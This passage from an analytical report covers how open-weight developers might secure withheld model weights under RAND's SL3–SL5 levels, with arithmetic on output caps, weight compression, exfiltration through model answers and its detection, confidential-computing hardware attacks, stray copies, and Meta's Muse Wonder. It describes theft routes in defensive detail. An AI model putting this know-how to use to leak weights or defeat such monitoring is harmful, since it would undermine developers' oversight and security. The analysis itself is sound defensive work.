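Some of these measures are already in use. Anthropic reported in May 2025 that an employee who needs access to its weights must log in with a physical key, give a reason and get a second person's approval, and that the permission expires automatically. By February 2026, Anthropic also required users of privileged cloud accounts to log in again every hour and blocked staff from writing weights to storage outside its secure area.

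However, Anthropic's protections were not meant to stop "sophisticated insiders", meaning anyone who has lasting access to systems that process the weights or can request temporary access. Anthropic said that stopping them and the most capable state attackers would take "security investments beyond what we've currently achieved". RAND's SL3 covers disgruntled employees and makes no exception for those with access. As of February 2026, one of the richest closed developers therefore did not claim to meet SL3 for its most trusted staff. An open-weight developer new to this work would probably need staff screening and strict caps on access as well as two-person approval.

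SL3 also requires two independent security layers, each of which should protect the weights even if an attacker completely breaks the other, for example by using a previously unknown software flaw. Testers attack each layer separately, and the whole system fails if either layer does.

A developer might use access controls as the first layer and an output limit as the second. If, for illustration, each had a 10% chance of failing and the failures were independent, both would fail 1% of the time. But if one administrator's account could switch off both, an attacker would only need to take over that account, so two products from different suppliers do not necessarily count as two layers.

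### How long would an output limit delay a thief?

*Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026), a paper on compressing the text that models produce, points out that if only 10 GB leaves a data centre, a thief can't have taken more than 10 GB, whatever the method of attack. An output limit relies on this, so it works only if it covers every way out, including a hard drive in someone's bag.

How much protection a limit gives depends on the size of the model. A model with one trillion parameters takes up 2,000 GB at 16 bits per weight. A thief may not need all of that, because models still perform decently at 4 bits per weight, which reduces the file to 500 GB. RAND advises developers to assume that a model's effective size is at most a tenth of its size in memory, or 200 GB in this case.

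RAND's example of an output connection passes 400 kilobytes (KB) per hour. Over a year that is

400 KB × 24 × 365 ≈ 3.5 GB,

so the 200 GB would take about 57 years to leave. Even if a thief used the whole connection for nothing else, the model would be obsolete long before the theft was complete.

RAND also suggests giving each approved researcher 1 GB of output per month, with a cap of, for example, 50 accounts. This is far less safe, because together the accounts can take out 50 GB a month. One account would need almost 17 years to take out the 200 GB, but all 50 could do it in four months if the researchers conspired or an attacker took over their accounts.

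The two examples are inconsistent. A connection limited to 400 KB an hour passes only about 290 megabytes (MB) a month, less than a third of one researcher's quota. RAND also says that the researchers can read no more than "about 100 bits per second", but 400 KB an hour is about 890 bits, or 110 bytes, per second, so RAND probably confused bits with bytes. A developer should calculate its own limit instead of copying the examples.

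The monthly quotas also break the rule that less than 1 percent of the weights should leave each year. One percent of 200 GB is 2 GB a year, which, split among 50 accounts, is about 3.3 MB each per month, or 1/300 of RAND's suggested quota. A researcher could still take out about half a million words of plain text a month, but few images or data files. The developer would have to slow even the 400 KB connection to about 230 KB an hour.

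### Is a tenfold discount enough?

The tenfold discount may be too small. RAND treats it as a minimum and says a larger one would be better. GLM-5.3's smallest compressed version, at 217 GB, is about a seventh of the model's size at 16 bits. RAND also warns that many models consist of specialised parts called experts, and that stealing perhaps a quarter of the weights might provide dangerous capabilities. A quarter of a 4-bit copy is one-sixteenth the size of the 16-bit original, a greater reduction than the discount assumes.

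Brown and colleagues found that a thief could compress weights much further than people normally do, because the thief can use computing power to restore the model afterwards. They estimate that compression by 16 to 100 times is possible with little loss. The lower figure comes from a test on a model with 1.5 billion parameters, which lost 1.6% of its accuracy on a standard knowledge test. The evidence for the higher figure is weaker and comes mainly from how closely the compressed weights of a larger model matched the originals. If compression by 100 times worked on the trillion-parameter model, the thief would need only 20 GB, which would take almost six years to transfer through the 400 KB connection but only 12 days with 50 monthly quotas.

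An output limit also gives the developer time to notice a theft. Brown and colleagues use a simple formula for this. If the defender has a chance p of detecting the thief each day, and the theft takes T days, it succeeds with probability

(1 − p)^T.

If the chance of detection were 1% per day (an invented figure), a four-month theft would succeed about 30% of the time and a 12-day theft about 89% of the time. This formula probably overstates the benefit of slowing a theft, because it treats each day's chance of detection as independent. If the monitoring system can't detect a thief's method on the first day, it may still be unable to on the hundredth.

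Limits as strict as RAND's may take years to reach. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 Protections* describes the company's own limits in May 2025 as preliminary. Anthropic expected to lower them over time until a thief would find it very difficult to finish stealing the weights before being detected. Setting the limits had already helped the company by forcing it to find out how data was leaving its systems.

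Strict output limits are much harder to apply when a model serves the public. Brown and colleagues assume that a typical user of a text service receives ten pages a day, or about 5,000 words. A million such users would receive about 30 GB a day, so a week's traffic would be larger than the discounted trillion-parameter model. At SL3 the output limit does not apply to this traffic, which goes through the reviewed functions. The developer therefore depends on those functions and on monitoring to keep weights out of the answers.

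Compression could help the defender here, because text compresses much better than weights. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* proposes that a service's most capable model give only very short answers to questions from a weaker model, which would then write the full reply to the user. The developer could then tightly limit the stronger model's output without cutting users off, but would have to check how much quality this design loses.

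The arithmetic may partly explain why RAND's experts disagreed sharply about output limits. A strict limit can be tolerable for a very large model that only a few researchers use, but on a popular service, a limit low enough to prevent theft could also block customers' normal use.

### Why small models are harder to protect

Output limits work by making large files slow to copy out, so they protect small models much less. A model with 30 billion parameters takes up 60 GB at 16 bits per weight and 15 GB at 4 bits. RAND's tenfold discount reduces the 16-bit size to about 6 GB.

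| | 1 trillion parameters | 30 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Size at 16 bits per weight | 2,000 GB | 60 GB |
| Size at 4 bits per weight | 500 GB | 15 GB |
| Size after the tenfold discount | 200 GB | 6 GB |
| Time to steal through a 400 KB per hour connection | 57 years | 1.7 years |
| Time to steal with one account at 1 GB per month | 17 years | 6 months |
| Time to steal with 50 such accounts | 4 months | Less than 4 days |

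The last figure is too optimistic because it holds only if the accounts spread their output evenly over the month. RAND would let researchers use their quota as they wish, so six could take out 6 GB in one day. If the thief can compress the weights by a factor of 16, as Brown and colleagues did with an even smaller model, four accounts are enough.

Confusing bits with bytes also matters more here. At 100 bits per second, the small model would seem safe for about 15 years, but it could be copied out over the 400 KB connection in less than two.

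RAND warned that output limits may become untenable if much smaller models gain dangerous capabilities. This matters particularly to open-weight developers, many of which are known for models small enough to run on a customer's own computer, such as Google's open Gemma models and Alibaba's Qwen family. The Qwen versions that Brown and colleagues tested have 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters. Even a developer that withholds a very large model may have trained a smaller one to imitate it. If the small version keeps the dangerous capability, it needs the same protection but is much easier to steal.

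The developer could tighten the limit to match. One percent of 6 GB is 60 MB a year, or about 7 KB an hour for the whole research team. With 50 accounts, each researcher could take out about 100 KB a month, roughly one chart, and few teams could work within that limit.

A looser limit may still be useful if the weights have to stay secret for only a few months. Sending the small model's 6 GB over the 400 KB connection would take 1.7 years, longer than a one-year lead over competitors. If the thief compressed the weights 16 times, the transfer would take about 13 months, leaving almost no margin.

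For a small model, the developer would do better to rely on the other two interfaces. Most staff can use reviewed functions, and the few who need the weights themselves can work in the isolated room. The door checks have to be strict, because a 15 GB file fits on an ordinary phone or memory stick.

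## What would Levels 4 and 5 add, and can they be met?

SL3 relies heavily on software to stop people copying the weights. A leading state may know several unpublished flaws in that software, so at SL4 RAND calls for simple, dedicated equipment to enforce the most important limits, instead of software or general-purpose hardware. SL5 calls for either cutting the weights off from outside networks or sealing them inside hardware that cannot release them.

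An open-weight developer could build most of SL4 today for a withheld model with a few hundred users, but current AI chips leave gaps that it can't close alone. No developer has shown that it can meet SL5. Even the richest closed developers reportedly fall short of both levels. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) relays a *Financial Times* report, based on two people familiar with the matter, that both companies are at or just below SL3.

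### What SL4 puts into hardware

At SL4 the weights exist only inside "protected setups", each of which may be a single server or a whole data centre. A protected setup is physically separate from everything else, including the developer's own offices, and has a few defined connections to the outside.

Everything that crosses the boundary passes through special chips that cannot run arbitrary code. The chips accept only requests to run the model or, if necessary, to fine-tune it. An ordinary server in the same position would have an operating system that an attacker could take over. The developer also removes cameras, speakers and Wi-Fi parts from the machines inside, and either removes their USB ports or fills the ports with glue.

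Other measures make an intruder easier to catch. Monitoring logs travel over a one-way link to a separate network, where the intruder can't erase them. Changes to the code that handles the weights wait at least 24 hours, so an attacker with two stolen staff accounts can't propose and approve a change overnight. Test software inside the setup repeatedly tries to copy itself to the internet to check whether the isolation still works.

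RAND also raises the number of independent security layers from two at SL3 to four at SL4 and eight at SL5, because states have many unpublished flaws to use. Suppose an attacker has a chance p of defeating each of n layers, and a chance c of finding one weakness that defeats them all, such as a corrupt administrator who controls everything. The chance of a successful theft is then

c + (1 − c)pⁿ.

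If p is 50% and c is zero (both figures are invented), theft succeeds 25% of the time against two layers, 6% against four and 0.4% against eight. If c is 5% instead, those rates rise to 29%, 11% and 5%. Beyond four layers, a developer may gain more by removing shared weaknesses than by adding layers.

RAND suspects that standard cloud service cannot meet these storage rules, though a "more boutique service" might. This is probably because a standard cloud customer can't choose the cables, glue the ports or ban other people's devices. The customer rents computing power in a hall full of other customers' machines, over a network that the provider designed for fast, flexible traffic. RAND says that a cloud arrangement is not secure enough unless the developer's hardware has at least a separate room, since a nearby device could eavesdrop on the machines.

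### How much work fits through the output cap?

The output limit at SL3 covers only some ways of working with the weights. At SL4 it covers every continuous connection out of the protected setup, including answers to users, and hardware enforces it, for example through a low-bandwidth cable. RAND suggests capping yearly output at about 5 percent of the size of the weights, but says more research is needed to set the figure accurately.

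For a model with one trillion parameters, and an effective size of 200 GB after RAND's tenfold discount, the cap is

0.05 × 200 GB = 10 GB a year, or about 317 bytes per second.

At four bytes per token, that is roughly 80 tokens per second shared among all users, about as fast as a single chatbot answer appears on a screen. Over a day it adds up to 27 MB, enough to send about 900 people ten pages of text each.

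| | 1 trillion parameters | 30 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Effective size | 200 GB | 6 GB |
| Output allowed per year at 5 percent | 10 GB | 300 MB |
| Tokens per second, all users together | 79 | 2.4 |
| Users who could each receive ten pages a day | About 900 | About 27 |

The cap applies only to data that leaves the setup, so the model could produce any amount of text inside it. A research team could run large safety tests and export only the scores, or let the model write and test software inside the setup and export only the finished program.

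The cap rules out a mass-market service, since a million users would need about 1,100 times as much output. It also prevents the team from exporting large collections of model-written text to train other models. Copying the 2,000 GB file over the network to a second data centre would take 200 years under the cap, so an approved copy would have to travel on a drive.

A thief who used the whole allowance would need 20 years to take 200 GB. That falls to two years if the developer calculates the 5 percent from the full file instead of the discounted size, or if the thief can compress the weights 100-fold, which Brown and colleagues consider possible. RAND also allows several protected setups, each with its own copy, and doesn't make clear whether they share one cap. They should share one, because a thief who controlled ten setups could take a different tenth of the weights from each.

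### Can a developer spot weights hidden in answers?

The cap is so tight because it is set as if every byte of output could be part of the weights. A developer that could show that most answers were genuine might safely allow more output.

In *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) developed a way to detect when an attacker who controls the server running a model hides pieces of its weights in ordinary-looking answers. Simple filters miss this because the attacker can choose words that still read naturally.

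The method relies on how a model generates text. The model assigns a probability to each possible next token, and a random number selects one. If the developer fixes the seed, which is the starting point for the random numbers, a second server can repeat the calculation and check whether the model would have produced each token. Checking the answer is more efficient than generating it, because the second server already has the whole text and can process its tokens in parallel.

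Small rounding differences occasionally cause the two servers to produce different tokens. A thief can hide data only in mismatches that rounding could explain. In tests on a model with 30 billion parameters, Rinberg and colleagues reduced the information that a thief could hide to less than 0.5% of the traffic. For a one-terabyte model on a service that sends out about a terabyte a day, they estimate that this would lengthen the theft from about one day to more than 200.

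Rinberg and colleagues present the work mainly as a step from SL3 to SL4, but it doesn't meet the SL4 cap on such a busy service. Half a percent of a terabyte a day is 5 GB, so the effective 200 GB of the trillion-parameter model could leave in 40 days. To keep hidden data below 10 GB a year, the service could send out at most 2,000 GB a year, enough for about 180,000 users at ten pages a day, or 200 times as many as the plain cap allows.

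This method allows for extra users, but it fails if an attacker takes over the checking server, whereas a bandwidth limit works even if the attacker controls every computer behind it. The checking server also needs its own copy of the weights, which the developer must protect. Nor can the method detect a model that reveals its weights as part of its normal behaviour. It is a good addition to a hardware cap, but a developer worried about attacks by states should hesitate to loosen the cap because of it.

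### What confidential computing protects so far

For SL4, RAND lists confidential computing "when available", which protects the weights while the model is running. RAND requires the protected part of the processor to withstand physical attack, create the encryption key itself and never release it. That part must also run only audited code that returns only the model's answers.

NVIDIA's chips have improved considerably since 2024, but they don't meet all of these conditions. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) describes the gaps in the H100 and how the next generation, Blackwell, closes several of them. Thiergart and colleagues point out that Blackwell still depends on the CPU to isolate its memory and check its code.

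| Protection | H100 | Blackwell |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypts data moving between the CPU and the AI chip | Yes | Yes |
| Encrypts weights in the AI chip's memory | No | Yes |
| Encrypts data moving directly between AI chips | No | Yes |
| Works without a protected CPU | No | No |

The last row matters because researchers have broken CPU protections. *TEE Anchor* (2026) describes two attacks from 2025, TEE.fail and Battering RAM, in which the attacker fits a small device between a server's memory modules and their slots. Current systems encrypt memory so that the same data at the same address looks the same until the key changes. In TEE.fail, the attacker records these patterns and uses them to extract secrets. In Battering RAM, the attacker makes several addresses point to the same place in memory.

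A software update can't fix this weakness, because the encryption takes place in the processor's hardware. An older Intel design for consumer computers resisted such attacks by varying the encryption with every write, but Intel has discontinued it, partly because it was slow. According to *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), the industry has moved towards protection that barely slows the computer, even if it is less resistant to physical attack. *TEE Anchor* concludes that waiting for a robust hardware fix is unrealistic as of 2026.

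*Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025) explains that the CPU's protected environment also has full power to configure the AI chip, so breaking into that environment could put the weights at risk even if the AI chip itself is secure. The paper also lists attacks on the links between the processors and on the AI chips, including some that read a chip's electromagnetic emissions.

These attacks require physical access to the machine, which SL4's guards and separate rooms make difficult. Confidential computing is therefore already worth using against remote hackers and a cloud provider's administrators. It offers less protection against a technician recruited by a state, which is one reason to keep a withheld model on the developer's own guarded machines.

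The performance overhead of confidential computing is better understood than it was. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) measured it for seven production models on a machine with eight Blackwell chips, but assumed that the security guarantee holds. It didn't measure traffic between machines, which it describes as structurally harder to protect, and training a very large model takes many machines. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) notes that work on confidential computing has focused on running finished models, and describes a substantial gap between demonstrations and production systems.

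RAND's SL4 benchmark calls for confidential computing that resists physical attack only "when available", so a developer could arguably meet the benchmark without it. The requirement to audit the source code behind all hardware would be harder to avoid. RAND names AI chips and network cards as a particularly large gap, and a developer can't audit a supplier's code without the supplier's help.

### SL5 and its 50 GB allowance

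Under SL5, developers can hold the weights on a completely isolated network or in purpose-built hardware modules that run and fine-tune the model but have no function for releasing the weights. RAND expects developers to use the isolated network for training and some research, and the modules for serving users.

The protection around them must match what the US government requires for top-secret intelligence. Armed guards watch the area at all times, and nobody works on the system alone. Staff frequently inspect every device in the isolated network (weekly, in RAND's example) for drill holes, swapped cables and planted bugs. If someone loses an encryption key, the data is lost permanently, because a thief could use any recovery method to steal the key. When the system breaks down, engineers may not connect an outside device to repair it, even if users have to wait.

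RAND lets up to 50 GB a month, or 600 GB a year, leave the isolated network. That is 60 times the SL4 cap for the trillion-parameter model. At that rate, the model's effective 200 GB could leave in four months. The allowance matches the SL4 cap of 5 percent a year only for a model with an effective size of 12,000 GB, or about 60 trillion parameters.

SL5 includes all of SL4, so the 10 GB cap should still apply to continuous connections. The 50 GB limit covers every form of communication, including discs and paper that people carry out, and several people must review and approve each item. Each storage device must also hold no more than a hundredth of the full weights, which is 20 GB in this example.

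Even so, the 50 GB limit is too high for most models, because it depends on reviewers recognising encrypted or disguised weights. It would allow eight copies a month of a model with 30 billion parameters and an effective size of 6 GB. A percentage would be safer than RAND's fixed number, and a developer could apply the 5 percent limit to all outgoing data, whether it leaves over the network or on physical media.

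In 2024 RAND judged that "achieving SL5 is currently not possible". Although it had left out measures that needed new research, many of the remaining measures did not exist as products, and RAND knew of no working version of the hardware module. It expected developers to need help from the national security community.

### The draft standard's sealed network

The SL5 Task Force's preliminary draft of March 2026 turns RAND's first option into a more detailed design. Thiergart and colleagues concentrate on things that take years to prepare, such as buildings and chips, because a lab can't add them quickly once it needs them.

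The design has two parts, one inside the other. The outer part is a network with no connection to the outside world, where staff and AI models do most of their research. It may join several sites through encrypted links, each with two encryption devices from different suppliers in case one has a flaw. The inner part consists of "weight enclaves", which hold the weights and the machines that use them. Only tested and signed code runs there, and nobody may write code interactively.

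Each enclave has a physical limit on outgoing data. The draft doesn't set a number for the limit, which depends on the lab's model size and expected attackers. It suggests ways to work within the limit, such as removing the model's intermediate reasoning from its answers or sending out only a research plan for weaker models to carry out.

The limit assumes that the model is much larger than the output people need from it. Where that isn't true, as may happen with a small model, the draft calls for other controls.

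The buildings follow ICD 705, the American rules for rooms that hold top-secret intelligence. Walls, floor and ceiling form a continuous barrier that blocks sound and radio signals. Windows are allowed only where a safety code requires them, and wireless devices are banned. People enter through two interlocking doors, and only staff in the highest of five sensitivity tiers may go in without an escort. The lab's own security chief may certify the building, though the draft leaves open whether self-certification is meaningful.

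The draft would require AI chips to protect the weights even if an attacker controls the rest of the computer or handles the chip itself. Besides Blackwell's dependence on the CPU, Thiergart and colleagues warn that an attacker might combine several permitted operations, each harmless by itself, into a program that leaks the weights. Their two suggested fixes still need work. The chip could check the order of operations, or the lab could merge the operations into larger blocks that it has verified as safe.

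Training across several sites may be impossible under these rules. In a common method, each site trains on different data, and the sites exchange corrections that can be as large as the model. A single exchange for the trillion-parameter model could be 2,000 GB. Any cap tight enough to stop weight theft would also stop this exchange, so the sites would have to send encrypted drives. The draft mentions one exchange a day as a speculative possibility for one type of training. It also raises the question of whether long-distance links can be safe from states at all, even with two encryption devices.

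An open-weight developer usually decides whether to withhold a model only after training it, when copies may already be on ordinary machines. If it expects to train a model that needs SL5, it has to build the enclave before training begins.

### Hardware that never releases the weights

RAND's second option is a device that Gekker and colleagues call a "secure weight module". It would store the weights and do all the computing inside one tamper-resistant box, leaving out the operating system and other general software that an attacker could exploit. They aim to keep the loss of speed below 10%.

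Several parts of the module do not exist yet. Nobody has designed a way of answering questions that provably limits how much each answer reveals about the weights. The module also needs a new chip that can only run models, and a casing that can withstand attack in a state's laboratory. Leading firms estimate that such a casing will take 18 months to four years to develop. Gekker and colleagues expect the complete module to take several years.

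Existing standards give limited help. RAND asks for an enclosure at level 6 of FIPS 140-3, the American standard for encryption hardware, but that standard has only four levels. Gekker and colleagues say that FIPS 140-3 was not designed explicitly with state attackers in mind.

Other recent designs solve parts of the problem:

- *Tessera* (2026) keeps weights encrypted until they are inside the AI chip and stops the rest of the computer from reading them there. Each chip has its own permanent key, so a stolen file is useless on another machine. The design is for small devices outside data centres.
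- *CloakLM* (2026) deals with an attacker who can already read an AI chip's memory. Common software stores weights in large continuous blocks and reads them in a predictable order. CloakLM scatters them, which makes a stolen copy harder to reassemble. It is meant to supplement confidential computing.
- Taalas, a chip company, builds a model's weights permanently into the circuits of a chip. *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026) reports a speed of about 17,000 tokens per second per user and describes the result as a physical moat around the model.

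The Taalas approach has drawbacks for a withheld model. The developer would presumably have to give the weights to the company that designs or makes the chips, and SL3 already bans third-party access. Each chip would also be a physical copy of the model that someone could steal and run. The chips' speed and permanence are not evidence that a state's laboratory couldn't read the weights from the circuits.

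Even a perfect hardware module would not stop distillation, in which an outsider trains another model on the withheld model's answers. Gekker and colleagues treat this as an unsolved problem for many uses. The more people a developer lets query its withheld model, the less it gains from hardware that protects only the weights.

### Could SL5 be ready in time?

The Task Force's target is 2028 or 2029, but Gekker and colleagues, writing in July 2026, refer to a timeline of more than five years, which means 2031 or later. The earlier date depends partly on chip makers. Thiergart and colleagues themselves warn that new security features take years to reach a chip and that labs must request them while the supplier is still designing it. The later date looks more realistic for a complete system, although a lab could have the buildings and the isolated network sooner.

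SL5 may come too late for the models that need it most. SL5 Task Force's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* says that, on the default path, AI research will probably be automated before anyone reaches SL5.

Some of the ideas are already spreading beyond AI labs. *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* describes draft guidance from NIST, the American standards agency, that recommends monitoring the tokens going in and out of AI data centres and sometimes isolating the centres physically. But following ordinary data centre guidance won't give a lab armed guards or intelligence about foreign spies. Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026) argue in *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* that the American government should take responsibility for securing frontier labs and not leave it to the companies.

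Such help would do little for Chinese open-weight developers such as DeepSeek and Z.ai. The Task Force's mission covers American labs, and its draft relies on American building rules and security standards. A Chinese developer would need equivalents from its own government, which might then gain access to the model. RAND's levels don't cover that risk, so a developer that wanted to keep a model from every state could find that the government help it needs for SL5 gives one state access.

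## How do the form and timing of withholding change the task?

The security levels describe how to protect weights that are in use on machines the developer knows about. A developer that withholds a model may not need to use it and may not know how many copies exist. The less it uses the model, the more protective measures it can drop. But it needs to have tracked its copies from the start, because guarding the main copy achieves little if a thief can take a forgotten one.

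### Five ways to hold a model back

A developer that withholds a model can delete the weights, store them unused, use them only for safety tests, use them for its own work, or sell access to the model as a service. Depending on the choice, the weights may be in up to five settings: training, research, internal use, a public interface and a partner's premises. The table below applies RAND's measures to each choice. It is an inference from those measures, not part of RAND's guidance.

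| Form of withholding | Settings that remain | What the developer can drop | What it still has to protect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleted | None | All protection of the weights | Training code, data and know-how |
| Stored encrypted and unused | None, only a storage site | Restricted interfaces, limits on answers, confidential computing | The file, its keys and the people who can reach them |
| Used only for safety tests | Research | Monitoring of customers, round-the-clock online service | Test machines and any altered versions that testers make |
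| Used inside the company | Research, internal use, perhaps further training | Checks on outside customers | Staff accounts and every internal tool connected to the model |
| Sold as a service | All except, perhaps, a partner's premises | Very little | Everything above, plus the public interface |

Deleting the model protects it best, but the developer can then no longer study or publish it. The developer also has to remove every copy, including backups that may be designed to resist deletion. If it encrypted each copy from the start, it can destroy the keys instead, which makes all the encrypted copies useless at once. This doesn't help if somebody saved an unencrypted copy.

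For a stored model, protecting the keys matters as much as protecting the file. The developer can split a key into five shares so that any three can restore it. If a thief had, for illustration, an independent 10% chance of obtaining each share, the chance of obtaining at least three would be under 1%. The developer is also less likely to lock itself out, since it can lose two shares and still open the file.

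RAND assumed that frontier models usually have to be available online, which limits how far a developer can isolate them. A model kept for safety tests doesn't have to be online, so it can stay on an isolated network, and only the test results have to leave. However, testers may train a version without safeguards to find out what someone misusing the model could do. That version is at least as dangerous as the original and needs the same protection.

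### Is a shelved model easier to secure than a served one?

A shelved model is easier to secure, although the advantage is smaller than it looks. Once nobody runs the model, an attacker can no longer exploit the software that runs it or send it questions. That removes all five AI-specific attack vectors on RAND's list: flaws in AI software, tampering with that software at its source, prompts that make a server run an attacker's code, reconstruction of the model from its answers, and distillation.

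For criminal gangs and insiders (OC3), RAND's experts scored 13 of the 38 attack vectors at 4 or 5, meaning a chance of success above 60%. Shelving the model removes three of these and leaves ten, including bribery, extortion and tricking an employee into giving up access. Some of the ten become harder if the file is offline and few people can open it, but the developer has to arrange that separately.

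A shelved model may also need protection for longer. If a served model faces a 5% chance of theft in its one year of use, and a shelved one faces 2% a year for five years, the shelved model's total risk is

1 − (1 − 0.02)⁵ ≈ 10%,

twice that of the served model. These figures are invented, and the served model also needs protection after its year of service if the developer keeps the weights. But they show why a developer should set a date to review whether it still needs a stored model, and delete it if not.

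A stored model is also at risk of neglect. Engineers watch a busy service all day, but a storage cabinet may go unopened for months, so the developer needs to keep checking the stored file and its access logs.

### Protecting a model before anyone has assessed it

A developer usually learns how dangerous a model is by testing it after training. By then its engineers may have copied the weights many times for ordinary reasons, and withholding the model doesn't remove or secure those copies. To address this problem, RAND suggests that developers might protect potentially risky models by default, before assessing them.

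The developer can drop precautions in a day if the tests go well, but it cannot reliably recall a copy that has left its control. That is a good reason to start strict. Full SL3 protection for every training run would be a heavy burden for a company that publishes nearly all its models, though, and most of the benefit probably comes from a few habits:

- recording every copy from the first one saved in training
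- encrypting each copy with a key that the security team controls
- keeping the weights off personal machines
- sending nothing to partners until the tests are finished

If a developer's previous model came close to a danger threshold, or an early version of the new one already does well on the relevant tests, the developer has reason to expect a dangerous result and should have the restricted interfaces ready before training ends. If it tests only the finished model, it will learn of the danger too late to do this.

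### Which copies would the developer have to find?

Suppose a developer trains a model for 13 weeks and then decides to withhold it. The numbers are invented, but the kinds of copies are ordinary.

| Stage | Copies | Number | Why someone might miss them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Weekly checkpoints, which are snapshots for restarting training after a failure | 13 | An automatic process saves them |
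| Training | Backups of those checkpoints at a second site | 13 | A different team manages them |
| Refinement | Versions for chat, coding and safety tests, and one without safeguards | 4 | They have different names and owners |
| Preparation for release | Compressed versions | 2 | The files are much smaller |
| Testing | Copies on research and test servers | 4 | Researchers made them for short experiments |
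| Preparation for release | Early copies for cloud, chip and software partners | 4 | They are on other companies' machines |

The developer has to find 40 copies. If it has a 2% chance of missing each one, independently of the others, the chance that it misses at least one is

1 − 0.98⁴⁰ ≈ 55%.

With only ten copies, the chance would be 18%, so making fewer copies during training helps before any search begins. Checkpoints from the first weeks may be too weak to matter, but the developer needs to test them before ignoring them.

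Attackers do well with stray copies. RAND's experts scored "additional (less secure) copies of sensitive data" as follows:

| Attacker class | Score | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| OC1, amateurs | 2 | 20–40% |
| OC2, opportunistic professionals | 2 | 20–40% |
| OC3, criminal gangs and insiders | 3 | 40–60% |
| OC4, standard state operations | 5 | More than 80% |
| OC5, top-priority state operations | 5 | More than 80% |

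Even a lone amateur has a real chance of stealing weights by finding a stray copy, which is true of only ten of RAND's 38 attack vectors. The scores factor in the chance that a stray copy exists, so the odds of theft may be higher for an open-weight developer that has always copied its models freely. In its summary of RAND's list, the law firm Hogan Lovells attributes the danger of extra copies to a lack of monitoring and oversight.

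Partners' copies are the hardest to deal with. Open-weight developers want a model to run well everywhere on the day they publish it. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) announced that the model was available on seven hosting platforms from its first day and optimised for chips from AMD, Apple, Intel and NVIDIA. Some of these companies probably had the weights in advance, or at least details of the architecture. If Meta had decided in the final week to withhold the model, it would have had to ask each company with a copy to delete it, and to rely on that company's word that it had.

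RAND's experts scored theft through vendors with access to information at 2 for OC3, 3 for OC4 and 4 for OC5, so partners are a bigger worry when the likely thief is a state. Copies that developers shared before release have also leaked. A developer can avoid much of this risk by giving partners a harmless stand-in with the same architecture, such as a model with random numbers for weights. Engineers can use it to check speed and compatibility, but not answer quality.

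### Meta opens Muse Spark and keeps Muse Wonder closed

Meta is the most prominent recent case of an open-weight developer withholding its best model. In August 2026 it promised to open a version of Muse Spark 1.2 within weeks, according to Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026). Fortune (2026) described Muse Spark 1.2 as Meta's most advanced model on the market at the time.

Meta said less about its next two models. It released Muse Spark 1.3 in early September without saying whether it would open the weights (Constantin, 2026, *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*). It launched the stronger Muse Wonder on 12 October, again without saying whether it would open the weights (Constantin, 2026, *Meta says its new Muse model has reached the AI frontier*).

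Three days later Meta published the weights of Muse Spark Open. Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, said the company "will generally not open-source our most powerful models" and gave "both safety and capabilities" as the reasons (Constantin, 2026, *Meta opens a weaker AI model while keeping the frontier closed*).

Wang's statement is about Meta's strongest models in general, and Meta gave no reason for keeping Muse Wonder closed when it announced Muse Spark Open. It said only that the open model had received extra safety training, because open weights raise separate considerations, and had met the company's thresholds for release. It did not say that Muse Wonder had failed those thresholds. "Capabilities" might mean dangerous abilities or an advantage that Meta does not want to give competitors. Meta's statements therefore show that safety is part of its reasoning, but not that it considers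 Muse Wonder too dangerous to publish.

Five weeks earlier Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's founder, had called it "quite dangerous" for rivals to train more advanced models without releasing them. Constantin considers this close to the opposite of Wang's policy. They are in tension but don't fully contradict each other, because Meta does let people use Muse Wonder.

Meta has chosen the most exposed form of withholding. Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026) announced that developers can use the model through a programming interface and a coding product, and that it will soon power Meta's assistant. Meta also plans to use it to develop specialised models for the assistant's users. Each of these may inherit some of Muse Wonder's abilities, so Meta would have to assess each one before publishing it. Constantin reports that Meta has already distilled one model, Muse Spark, into a smaller one, Muse Glimmer, whose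 weights it published in August. People could download Muse Glimmer two months before Meta opened a version of Muse Spark.

Wang's word "generally" leaves room for Meta to publish Muse Wonder later. Muse Spark 1.2 was Meta's best model in August, and Meta published a version of it in October, after launching two newer models. If Meta does the same with Muse Wonder, it may need to protect the weights for months rather than years. But Meta has not promised to do so, so its security team should plan for a longer period.

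### What a published sibling gives away

A related model published by the same developer can give a thief the architecture and working software, and can show what hardware is enough to run the withheld one.

Meta disclosed that Muse Spark Open has 816 billion parameters, uses 42 billion of them for each token, and runs on seven widely used software packages. If Muse Wonder has a similar design, a thief could probably run it on the same software with small changes. The designs may differ, since Meta says Muse Wonder builds on larger base models than Muse Spark 1.3.

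The hardware is also within reach. Meta says that Muse Spark Open runs on two Apple desktop computers with up to 512 gigabytes (GB) of memory each. At one byte per parameter the model takes up 816 GB, which fits. Each computer reads 1.2 terabytes of memory per second, so if the two take turns working on each token, the upper limit is

1,200 GB per second ÷ 42 GB per token ≈ 29 tokens per second.

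That is fast enough for one person's use. A model three times as large would fit on five such computers if the software could spread it across them. Tse and colleagues expected the danger from open weights to come mainly from well-resourced actors because large models are costly to run, but cost is a weaker barrier when a few desktop computers are enough.

A published sibling can also make the theft itself easier. Suppose a developer publishes an 816-billion-parameter model and withholds a version trained a little further. The thief can download the published model and steal only the differences. If one bit per parameter were enough to record them, the stolen file would be 102 GB, compared with 1,632 GB for the full weights at 16 bits per parameter. RAND's tenfold discount for compression would reduce the full weights only to 163 GB, so an output limit based on that size would be too loose.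 A developer can avoid this problem by not publishing a close relative of a model it withholds.

I don't think the risk justifies keeping all sibling models secret, since RAND considers architecture hard to protect anyway. An open-weight developer should assume that a thief already has working software, and its security plans should not rely on keeping the design secret.

### Know-how that weight security cannot protect

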